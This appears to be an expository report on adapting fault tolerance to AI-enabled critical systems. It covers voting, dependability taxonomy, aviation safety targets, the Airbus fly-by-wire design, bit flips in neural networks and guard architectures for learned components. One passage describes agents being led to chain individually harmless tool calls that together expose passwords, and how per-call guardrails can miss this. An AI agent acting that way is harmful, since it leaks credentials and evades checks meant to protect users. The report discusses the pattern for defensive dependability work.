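# Can AI-enabled critical systems still be treated as a fault-tolerance problem?

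## What fault tolerance does and what a learned component is

Fault tolerance is the branch of computer engineering that deals with keeping a system working correctly after some of its parts fail. Its tools are spare components, checks that catch a wrong result before anyone acts on it, ways to return the system to a good state, and estimates of how often these measures will fail. Engineers developed these tools for relays, processors and hand-written programs. Many critical systems now also contain learned components, which are parts that developers train on data instead of programming from a specification. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and a language model that reads alarms and issues commands.

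In May 2026, Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), which has brought together specialists in dependable computing since the early 1980s, addressed whether established dependability methods still apply to AI systems. In IFIP WG 10.4's *The Past Shapes the Future* (2026), the summary of its 89th meeting in Kaunas, Lithuania, the group holds that AI systems have failure modes "outside the scope of traditional dependability frameworks". Their behaviour is partly random, it changes when conditions drift away from the training data, and outsiders can hardly tell whether it matches what the designers intended. The group also holds that engineers should adapt the core principles, including redundancy and fault tolerance, rather than abandon them. These positions are compatible only if somebody can work out which principles survive the adaptation. The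 meeting was small, with 23 participants, 19 of them from Europe, according to the slides of IFIP WG 10.4's *Business Meeting* (2026).

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The founding result predates the working group. In lectures at the California Institute of Technology, printed in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how accurate a machine can be when every part sometimes malfunctions. He called the parts organs (a relay, a vacuum tube or a nerve cell, for example) and gave each the same probability ε of malfunctioning on any one operation, independently of everything else in the machine. Without correction, these errors accumulate. In his example, a memory cell stores a bit by keeping a pulse circulating. By his formula, with ε at 0.005, the stored bit is barely more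 reliable than a coin toss after 500 cycles.

The cure is to do the work three times and take a vote. Suppose three copies of a component each answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability p on a given demand (one occasion on which the system needs a correct output), and they fail independently. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Together:

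P(vote wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01 this comes to about 0.0003, so the vote fails less than a thirtieth as often as a single copy. The gain depends on p being small. At p = 0.5 the vote is no better than a single copy, and above that it is worse. The gain depends even more on the copies failing independently. If all three always failed on the same demands, the vote would fail with probability 0.01, the same as a single copy.

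The voter is a component too, of course. Von Neumann's majority organ also malfunctions with probability ε, so if each input is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the voter misfires once in a thousand operations, the 0.0003 above becomes 0.0013, and the voter accounts for about three quarters of it. If the vote is repeated stage after stage and ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts toward one half wherever it started, and the output eventually carries no information. If ε is below 1/6 and the inputs start out better than a coin toss, the error settles at a stable level, which for small ε is about ε + 3ε². The famous result therefore depends on keeping the organs' error rate below 1/6, and even that limit assumes the most favourable wiring.

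Von Neumann proved a construction that works for any network, but it needed ε below 0.73 per cent and roughly tripled the number of organs for every further step in the chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ organs. He therefore turned to bundles, in which N parallel lines carry each signal. The bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of the lines fire and no if at most 7 per cent do; anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a further layer of organs pushes the bundle toward the nearer extreme. With ε at 0.005, a designer can then make the chance of a malfunction as low as the task requires by adding lines. For a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run eight hours between errors, he calculated 14,000 lines per signal, which he judged impractical for the technology of his day. Later engineers had far better components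 and could use just three or four copies.

Von Neumann's whole argument depends on the assumption that malfunctions are independent, as he acknowledged. He wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume that malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but he did not analyze that case. Even within his own bundles, he had to shuffle the lines between stages so that errors with a shared origin would not reach the same voter together.

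### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary took longer to settle. A joint committee started on it in 1980, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published the now-standard version in 2004, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A system delivers correct service when it performs its intended function for its users. A failure is a departure from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what an investigator judges the cause to be.

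A programmer might type a plus instead of a minus in brake-controller code that runs only on ice. The wrong sign is a fault, and it lies dormant while the roads are dry. On the first icy morning, the code runs and stores a wrong wheel speed in memory, which is an error. A plausibility check may discard the value before it affects the braking. If the value reaches the brakes and the car does not slow down, the controller has failed. The chain then starts again one level up, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it.

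In this report, a system fails when it does not perform its function, even if it meets its specification. Avižienis and colleagues note that this can happen when the specification omits something important or gets it wrong, and they call such a defect a specification fault. They also acknowledge that people may recognise the failure only after it has happened, and may then disagree about whether it was one.

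Their taxonomy has four means of making a system dependable:

- Fault prevention keeps faults from getting in, through design rules, strict programming languages and orderly development.
- Fault removal finds and corrects the faults that got in anyway, by testing, inspection and mathematical proof.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many remain, how often they will cause trouble and how bad the trouble will be.
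- Fault tolerance avoids failures while faults are present.

A fault-tolerant system detects an error and recovers from it. It can return to a state it saved before the error (rollback), move to a new state from which it can continue (rollforward), or use enough redundancy to cancel the error out, as the two-out-of-three vote does. It may then deal with the fault that caused the error by locating the faulty part, isolating it and switching in a spare. A vote that masks a failed copy can also hide the fact that only two copies are left, so practical systems report disagreements as well as masking them.

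A mechanism's coverage is a measure of how well it does its job. For error detection, it is the share of errors caught in time to act on them. Low coverage limits how reliable the whole system can be. If a main computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the switchover mechanism detects 99 per cent of those failures, an undetected failure will still occur about once in a million hours, however many spares are available.

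Which technique works depends on where the fault came from. Physical faults, such as a worn contact or a bit flipped by radiation, mostly strike one copy at a time, so identical copies are a good defence against them. A design fault (a "development fault" in the 2004 taxonomy) is present in every copy. If three identical brake controllers share a sign error, all three compute the same wrong wheel speed, and voting among them doesn't catch it. Some design faults, called elusive, appear only under a rare combination of timing and internal state, and rolling back and trying again often helps with those. For a design fault that the same input triggers every time, Avižienis and colleagues hold that identical copies don't help and that the channels have to perform the same function through separate designs, an approach called design diversity.

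### Stopping, carrying on and the one-in-a-billion target

Some systems can reach a safe state by stopping. A train can brake and a factory robot can freeze, so they only need to detect an error and stop, and two copies that compare outputs are enough for that. An airliner at cruising height has no such state. Its flight controls must keep producing correct outputs, which requires a third copy or some other way to tell which of two disagreeing copies is right. Aerospace specifications abbreviate such requirements. For example, FO/FS (fail-operational, then fail-safe) means that the system must keep working after one fault and end up safe after the next. A driverless car falls between these cases because it can stop, but stopping suddenly in a tunnel or the fast lane is itself hazardous.

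For civil aircraft, the usual target is that each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe, gives this figure. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. The limits are on the order of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which are less severe. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from an overall aim of fewer than one accident in ten million flight hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed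 a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

No manufacturer achieves a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour with one part. If two channels fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic and counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

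The FAA does not class a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as a failure. It calls such a mistake an "error", which is not the sense that Avižienis and colleagues give the word. Where a system is too complex for exhaustive testing, the agency accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct these mistakes. The work is more rigorous when the possible harm is worse. For design mistakes, then, evidence about the development process largely takes the place of the measured failure rate used for hardware.

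Road vehicles may need similar figures. IFIP WG 10.4's *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*, an undated white paper, gives 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per hour as an example of a suitable limit. It also asks whether designers should keep machine learning out of vehicle control and, if not, how they could detect its unpredictable results and limit the damage.

### How developers make and use a learned component

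A conventional component has a written specification and code that a programmer wrote to meet it, so a reviewer can check the code against the specification. For a learned component, an optimisation procedure replaces the programmer, and a collection of examples replaces most of the specification.

Consider the pedestrian detector. Its developers collect a great many road images and have people draw a box around every pedestrian. The network is a very long formula that turns the pixel values of an image into a list of boxes, each with a score, and the formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training commonly starts from random weights. A program feeds in a batch of images, measures how far the network's boxes are from the hand-drawn ones, computes for every weight which way a small change would reduce the discrepancy, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction.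 Then it takes the next batch. Over many thousands of rounds it searches for weights θ that make the average discrepancy small:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n training images, yᵢ the boxes that people drew on it, f_θ the network with weights θ, and L the loss function, which measures the discrepancy between the network's output and those boxes. After training, the developers measure the error rate on images held back from training, freeze the weights and copy them into every car in the series.

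On the road, the network processes many images a second, and every box with a high enough score goes to the software that plans the car's path. An inspector who opened the file of weights would find no definition of a pedestrian. The error rate from the held-back images is good evidence of how the network will perform on roads that resemble those images, and weaker evidence for other roads. Suppose the network misses a woman carrying a large sheet of cardboard. In the taxonomy's terms, the detector has failed, the car's picture of the road contains an error, and the car as a whole fails only if no other sensor or check makes up for it. The fault is harder to identify. It might be a gap in the training images, though some would deny that there was a fault at all.

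A language model gets its weights by a similar procedure from different data. The examples are pieces of text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on scores that people or automatic checks give to its outputs. In use, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Because of the random draw, the same request can get different answers.

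An agent is a language model inside a further loop. An electricity company might use one to look after its computer network. A control program gives the model a written instruction, the latest alarm and a list of tools, such as reading a log or restarting a server. If the model outputs a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the text and runs the model again, until the output indicates that the job is done. A wrong conclusion at one step therefore becomes part of the input to the next. IFIP WG 10.4 warns that such loops can degrade performance and that a sequence of individually harmless tool calls can cause harm. For example, an agent might copy a configuration file containing the network's passwords to a shared folder, then give a contractor access to that folder. Either action alone may be harmless, but together they expose the passwords to the contractor.

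The detector and the agent are both learned components, but protecting them poses very different problems. The detector answers the same question each time in a fixed format, and a person checking the image later can nearly always tell whether the answer was right. The agent's tasks vary from one alarm to the next, and several courses of action may be acceptable. Three agents could propose three different sensible repairs, leaving a voter with no majority to select.

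### Four assumptions

The methods of fault tolerance take certain things for granted about the parts they protect. There are four that matter most for learned components.

1. Correct service has a definition. Votes, checks and failure counts all presuppose that someone can tell a right output from a wrong one. The taxonomy of 2004 expects specifications to contain faults, but it does expect a specification. The detector has labelled images where the description of a pedestrian would be, and the agent has an instruction in ordinary English.

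2. Failures do not coincide. Identical channels protect against physical faults on the assumption, as Avižienis and colleagues put it, that "hardware components fail independently". Copies of one trained network hold the same weights and turn the same image into the same boxes, so any protection has to come from networks that differ, and the question is how much they differ where it counts.

3. Errors are detectable, and in time. A crashed processor goes silent, and a corrupted word in memory fails its parity check. A missed pedestrian looks exactly like an empty road. The output arrives punctually and in the proper format, and the car may have a second or two in which to find out that it is wrong.

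4. The parts are separable. Designers draw boundaries that errors should not cross, so that one bad component does not corrupt its neighbours and an engineer can analyse each part by itself. A single network that runs from camera to steering has few such boundaries inside it, and an agent with a dozen tools reaches across the ones around it. The Kaunas summary favours architectures that engineers can take apart and audit, even at some short-term cost in performance. Not everyone there need have agreed: IFIP WG 10.4's *Session 3 summary* records a lively discussion of whether decomposable or end-to-end designs give more confidence that a system is dependable.

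## The case that learned components are one more kind of unreliable part

A voter that compares three outputs works the same way whether the one that disagrees came from a worn contact, a programmer's mistake or a gap in a training set. People who regard learned components as one more kind of unreliable part start from this fact. Von Neumann gave each component a probability of malfunctioning and never asked why it did. Avižienis and colleagues count any component's failure as a fault in the system around it, whatever happened inside the component. On this view, a neural network that misses pedestrians is a part with a failure rate, and engineers already know how to handle such parts.

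In the undated talk *Towards using ML in critical applications*, Pataricza compares the fault rates allowed in critical systems with those of their parts. Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest grade in industrial safety standards, allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ faults per hour, while typical electronic components produce 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. Designers close this gap of at least a hundredfold by the way they combine the parts. Critical systems also run on typical software, which has one to ten faults per thousand lines. For AI, Pataricza gives question marks instead of a fault rate.

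Pataricza then fits machine learning into architectures that fault-tolerance engineers have long used. In one, a network runs beside a conventional program, and the system stops if their outputs differ too much. In another, the network runs first, and a conventional program takes over if a check finds a problem with the output or finds that the input doesn't resemble the training data. He concludes that proper wrappers can eliminate the failures that machine learning introduces. That holds only if the check catches the wrong outputs and the conventional program can do the job. Developers often use a network because no conventional program does the job well, as with finding pedestrians, so the fallback may have to be something more modest, such as braking.

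Another argument is that the field has expanded to cover new kinds of fault before. Von Neumann dealt with random malfunctions. Later researchers added design faults, which N-version programming addresses by having separate teams write versions of the same program. They also added Byzantine faults, in which a faulty part may send any wrong value, and different ones to different receivers. Designers who protect against Byzantine faults assume a limit on how many parts are faulty at once, but nothing about how those parts behave. They therefore allow for a language model that produces a plausible but false server log, provided that the other parts don't produce the same one.

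At the Kaunas meeting, in *When life gives you lemons, make lemonade*, Sangchoolie (2026) asked whether AI developers were repeating earlier work. He compared AI models, whose outputs are probabilistic and sometimes unreliable, with transistors that vary and degrade, citing a 2005 article on building reliable systems from such transistors. For the models, he proposed guardrails, which are checks that handle unreliable outputs but reduce performance somewhat. He also pointed to recent work that scores agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as well as accuracy. Dependability researchers have long judged systems by similar attributes.

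Sangchoolie's closing advice was to work out when to use the old methods and when to develop new ones, and his own work gives an example of the old ones fitting poorly. He is studying how to assess code written by AI agents, using quality metrics from a review of 104 papers, and he worries that most of those metrics were designed for code written by people. He also reported that over 90 per cent of the agents in one evaluation were vulnerable to attackers who chain individually harmless tool calls, which a guardrail could miss if it checked each call separately.

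IFIP WG 10.4 goes further than either speaker, arguing that the technical knowledge needed to build more dependable systems already largely exists but that regulators and markets give too little reason to apply it. It cites forensic software that somebody claimed in court had a false positive rate of one in a million, when a principled analysis found a rate closer to one in eight. It also cites the Horizon scandal, in which faulty software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people in the British Post Office's branches. Both cases are evidence that institutions neglect known methods, but not that those methods are enough for learned components, which is the point in dispute.

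### How Airbus introduced critical software

The best precedent for the continuity view comes from civil aviation. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320, which entered service in early 1988, was the first of a family of airliners in which computers normally control all of those surfaces. *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026) describes this as disruptive because it put software into a critical application and limited the pilot's authority. For example, the software can stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

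Airbus introduced digital flight control in steps. Concorde already had electrical controls, but they were analogue and had a mechanical backup. On the A310, in the early 1980s, digital computers moved only the slats, flaps and spoilers, and the crew could cope without them. Traverse also stresses early tests with pilots, on Concorde in 1978 and on an A300 in 1983 and 1985.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 account by company engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the resulting architecture. When the pilot of an A340-600 pulls back on the stick, the first primary computer works out how far to move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The computer has two channels, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command channel calculates the order to the actuators, and the monitoring channel checks that the command channel is working correctly.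 If their results diverge significantly, whichever channel detects the problem opens relays that cut the computer off from the rest of the aircraft, so that it sends no output instead of a wrong one.

If the faulty computer only went silent, the aircraft would have no pitch control. So a second primary computer, already switched on, takes over almost instantly, using different actuators and hydraulic circuits. Keeping the spares switched on also reveals hidden faults before the spares are needed. If the second computer fails too, a secondary computer takes over, followed by another if that one fails. Any one of the four can control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that an airline could take off with one out of order.

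The secondary computers protect against mistakes that all the primary ones share. On the A380 they have a different type of processor and run different software, generated with different tools from a different functional specification. They also lack some of the protections that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle, and Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust because they are simpler. The aircraft similarly loses protection in stages when sensors fail. The software enforces those limits when all three air data and inertial units are working. With one unit left it only warns the pilot, and with none the controls respond much like those of a conventional aircraft.

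Regulators had not clearly required the system to tolerate design mistakes, and a stringent development process could have satisfied them. Airbus used both a stringent process and dissimilar computers. Traverse and colleagues cite two flights as proof that the dissimilar computers were worth having. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both of the main computers for the elevators and ailerons shut down, apparently because one batch contained a component that could not withstand the temperatures in its specification. On an A340, a peculiar failure of a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. In each case the identical computers failed together, and the crew could fall back on the dissimilar ones.

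Two incidents reported by the manufacturer's own engineers are thin evidence. Both began in hardware, so neither shows different software making up for a software mistake. The precedent also depends on a precise specification, which learned components lack. Airbus engineers used a graphical language, in which every symbol has a formal definition, to specify what each computer had to calculate. The monitoring channel can detect a wrong elevator command because the specification determines the correct one.

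### Assurance in proportion to the harm

IFIP WG 10.4 wants AI to be introduced into aviation, cars and infrastructure with the same rigour as earlier disruptive technologies. It recommends independent assessment, validation in stages, and assurance levels proportionate to the consequences of failure. It also wants assurance cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, to be kept valid as the system changes rather than written once and filed away.

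Traverse's talk applies the same approach to the cockpit. Airbus's Disruptive Cockpit project had an independent assessment panel, collected feedback from airline pilots and tested its critical technologies in flight. These technologies covered automatic take-off and landing, taxiing, and continuing a flight to a safe landing. He distinguishes three roles for AI by how often a crew would need them. An "advisor" would help frequently, with air traffic control messages, document searches or choosing a trajectory. A "virtual co-pilot" would step in rarely, for instance to detect that a pilot was incapacitated and land the aircraft safely. A "savior" would act only in exceptional cases that required inventing a solution.

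Traverse pairs these roles with letter grades for the rigour of development assurance, where level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. He suggests C for the advisor and B for the virtual co-pilot and the savior, each with a question mark. A crew using the advisor is under no stress and has time to reject its mistakes. A crew that needs the savior is stressed and can hardly check its suggestions, but such situations are extremely rare. If the savior were needed once in 10⁷ flight hours and failed one time in a hundred, it would fail when needed once in 10⁹ hours. This calculation does not include the risk that the savior acts when nobody needs it, which may be why Traverse leaves its activation to the crew.

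This is a sensible way to decide where AI should go first. It doesn't specify what level B work on a trained network would involve, as the question marks indicate. IFIP WG 10.4 itself lists quantitative acceptance criteria for machine learning among the tasks for 2026 to 2030.

### Flipped bits in a neural network

The methods transfer most directly to physical faults in the hardware that runs a network. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a memory cell or processor register, and a signal in one wire can disturb the signal in the next, an effect called crosstalk. In *Rethinking dependability from ground up*, Völp (2026) told the Kaunas meeting that individual transistors are becoming less reliable. He cited an analysis in which rough copper wiring lengthened the delay from crosstalk about nineteenfold in the worst case. He expects manufacturers to keep making hardware appear fault-free,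 but at significantly increasing cost. The group concluded that designers can no longer assume their software runs on fully reliable hardware.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a network's weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the size of the number) and 23 for the fraction. For a weight of 0.5, the 32 possible flips have these effects:

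| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| One of the other seven exponent bits | between about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Seventeen of the 32 flips change the weight by less than one per cent. One makes it absurdly large.

Suppose this weight belongs to the first layer of the pedestrian detector. That layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the error enters thousands of results at once, and each of those feeds many calculations in the next layer. If the weight has become 10³⁸, the error overwhelms the correct values it is added to, and after a few layers the boxes are meaningless. If it has become 0.75, later layers combine the error with many correct values, so a pedestrian's score might fall only from 0.94 to 0.93,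 and the car still brakes. Many networks also replace negative intermediate values with zero, which removes an error that pushed a value far down but not one that pushed it far up. A flip in an intermediate result affects one image, whereas a flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the weights.

Engineers measure these effects by fault injection. They run the network on a set of images and record its outputs, then run it again with one bit flipped at a random place and moment and compare the results. They repeat this thousands of times. Some flips make no difference. Others crash the program or produce a value that is not a number, which other software can detect. The dangerous outcome is silent data corruption, a wrong result that triggers no alarm. If 1 per cent of 3,000 random injections ended that way, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.36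 percentage points. Multiplying the share of flips that cause silent corruption by the rate at which bits flip in service gives an estimated failure rate, the kind of figure that Pataricza's question marks stand for.

The protections are familiar too:

- Range checks use the fact that the worst flips produce enormous values. Developers record the largest value that each layer produces on ordinary images, and the program cuts off anything above it. A sign flip from 0.5 to −0.5 gets past such a check.
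- Error-correcting codes store extra bits with the data, commonly eight for every 64. After a single flip, the pattern of mismatches shows which bit is wrong, and the memory restores it. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that error-correcting memory does not cover flips inside the processor, in its registers and cache.
- Checksums can cover some of the arithmetic. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If C = AB, then adding up the rows of A and multiplying the resulting single row by B must give the sum of the rows of C. For matrices of a thousand rows and columns, this costs well under one per cent of the original multiplication. Rounding forces the engineer to allow a small tolerance, so small errors can slip through.

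Training calls for checkpoint and restart, a form of the rollback in the 2004 taxonomy. The program periodically saves the weights and the state of the training procedure, and after a crash it resumes from the last copy. Suppose that a run uses 10,000 processors, each fails on average once in 50,000 hours, and any failure halts the run. Something then fails every five hours, and a training run of several weeks would practically never finish without checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time as well. If a save takes C minutes, the mean time between failures is M minutes and the program saves every T minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

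C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost in crashes, which averages half an interval per crash. Their sum is smallest when T = √(2CM). If C is one minute and M is 300 minutes, the program should save about every 24 minutes, and it loses about 8 per cent of its time, plus the time spent restarting.

The formula isn't specific to neural networks, and engineers can use it equally well for a weather simulation. But it assumes that failures are noticeable. If a processor returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, the program saves the damaged weights in its checkpoint, and going back to that checkpoint restores them.

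### The A320 recall of 2025

Corrupted bits can still cause trouble in mature, certified systems. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, 22 people suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened during a switchover between two elevator and aileron computers. According to the 2006 account, such a switchover should cause at most a limited jerk.

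Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the company traced the vulnerability to one model of the computer running software version L104. This was the newest version, and Airbus found that going back to the previous one removed the risk, according to Aviation Week's *EASA orders immediate Airbus A320 flight control software changes*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to make the change before the next flight, except for a few positioning flights without passengers. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially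 affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for the modification, according to a further statement by Airbus (2025).

A software update could make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation because protection against flipped bits depends partly on software, according to Daniels, who has developed safety-critical avionics software. On the A380's landing gear system, he and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted, so that the program could spot a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other channel did not cross-check. He calls this a guess, and the NTSB was still investigating when he wrote in May 2026. EASA's directive of July 2026 describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

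Semiconductor Engineering's *Airbus A320 Recall* attributes the problem to the limits of triple voting when many bits flip at once, but Traverse and colleagues describe pairs of command and monitoring channels in these computers, with no three-way vote. The article gives sounder advice on testing, which is that random fault injection estimates the average risk, but engineers need deliberately aimed faults to find the worst case. The same applies to a neural network in which flipping one particular bit of a 32-bit weight makes the weight enormous, while flipping most of the other bits hardly matters.

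On the continuity view, the recall shows that an update can remove a protection that earlier versions had. A manufacturer that replaces a network's weights or the program that runs them has to repeat the analysis of hardware faults, as it would for ordinary flight software.

### Where the hardware evidence stops

The A320's elevator and aileron computers run conventional code, and the faults in question were in the hardware beneath it. Fault injection in a neural network also measures only the effects of hardware faults, such as a flipped bit that makes the hardware depart from the calculation that training produced. The dispute over learned components is about whether that calculation was right.

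In a fault-injection experiment, the engineer compares the network's output with what the same network produces on the same image without the flipped bit. If the undisturbed network misses the woman carrying the sheet of cardboard, the miss counts as the correct result. Error-correcting memory preserves the weights that produced the miss, the range checks detect nothing unusual, and a second processor running the same network misses her too.

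## The case for guarding a learned component and the case for assuring it

An engineer who protects the pedestrian detector against flipped bits must still decide how far to trust its calculations. On the continuity view, those calculations have a failure rate that a suitable architecture compensates for. Two other camps keep most of the dependability framework but deny that a learned component has a known failure rate. One trusts the network as little as possible and relies on guards, simpler components that can override it. The other tries to justify trusting the network by setting requirements for its data, training and behaviour.

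Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International favor guarding the learned component. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, last revised June 2025), they call this the dependability perspective, and they call assuring the component itself the trustworthiness perspective. They see a spectrum between the two. A developer's place on it depends on how much the assurance case relies on the quality of the network, from not at all at the dependability end to more heavily toward the trustworthiness end.

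### The argument for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish improving a component from assuring it. Assurance, in their sense, is a justified claim that a certain kind of failure will happen no more often than a stated limit, such as once in a million demands. Developers could halve the number of pedestrians their detector misses and still be unable to justify any particular limit.

Testing alone cannot supply that basis for a critical system, because nobody can test for long enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For aircraft software, engineers get the missing confidence by understanding the system. They show that the specification captures what the system must do in its environment, that the code meets the specification, and that any code the requirements did not call for does no harm. If the brake controller has a plus sign where a minus should be, a reviewer who compares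 the code with the specification can find the mistake even if no test car ever drives on ice. Once such checks give good reason to think that few faults remain, a feasible amount of testing can complete the case.

Reviewers can't make these checks on a trained network because they have no detailed specification to compare its weights with. No one can identify the weights that the detector doesn't need and show that they are harmless, either. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have linked some learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but they consider this well short of the understanding that assurance requires.

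In conventional critical systems, engineers mainly try to avoid faults, and they use fault tolerance chiefly against hardware failures. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that with learned components, engineers must rely mainly on fault tolerance instead. They compare this to how engineers have long handled "software of uncertain pedigree", such as a commercial program whose development nobody can vouch for. The safety of the whole system then depends on the guard, and the assurance case needs only weak assumptions about the network.

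Conventional systems don't always meet this argument's standard of understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves list disasters in which components interacted in ways nobody had anticipated. One involved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. But investigators could find the bad assumptions behind MCAS, and Boeing could correct them. The developers of the pedestrian detector can add pictures of people carrying cardboard and retrain it, but they can't read the new weights to see what else has changed.

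### What a guard can see

For some systems, a guard is easy to build. Suppose a neural network flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Engineers can assure both without knowing anything about the network. Designers can also change the task so that a guard becomes possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle on an isolated track, where it doesn't need sophisticated perception.

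A car in traffic is a much harder case. Its perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a model of the surroundings, including lanes, vehicles, people and where they seem to be heading. Other software uses the model to choose a manoeuvre. A guard can check the manoeuvre against the model with ordinary physics, and engineers can assure that check. But if the perception network has missed the woman carrying the sheet of cardboard, she isn't in the model, and the guard approves a path that would hit her.

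Detecting somebody isn't enough either. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the sequence of labels that the car gave her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar |
| 5.2 | other | lidar |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | lidar |
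| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar |
| 1.5 | unknown | lidar |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar |

Because the car kept changing its label for the pedestrian, it never established where she was going. Uber's method of combining sensor data was particularly poor. Developers now have better methods, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody knows how to assure those either.

A guard for a car could use radar, without a neural network, to trigger the brakes when something solid is close ahead. Engineers can assure such a device within narrow limits, but it does little beyond them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a US study in which it took 37 categories to classify accidents with human drivers. Some hazards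 involve no collision, such as the dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of San Francisco's emergency services.

Their solution is to add a layer between the main system and the emergency brakes. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer would also detect only an obstruction, but it would do so earlier and could change lanes. This layer may use a neural network, because the proof of safety doesn't depend on it. It only has to make hard braking rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate. Nuclear power stations similarly have a limitation system that acts before the shutdown system has to.

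An emergency brake is a weaker guard than a nuclear shutdown system because it covers only one kind of accident, while the shutdown system covers the plant's critical safety limits. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose several emergency systems, each for a narrow set of conditions such as dense traffic or open highway, and a detector that selects the right one. They admit that the detector may also need machine learning to recognise the conditions, although its task would be simpler. For a car on city streets, their architecture gives strong assurance against accidents that a simple sensor can detect in advance, but only a reasonable hope of preventing the others.

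Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo reach a similar position in their work on vehicle architectures. They want to balance the efficiency of machine learning against trustworthiness. Their design, Savvy, combines predefined control rules with decisions from learned models, within limits on how long the car may take. For example, if an elephant is on the road, the car should detect early that there is an object ahead, rather than refine its identification of the elephant until just before hitting it. This is a position paper, and they were still evaluating the design when they published it.

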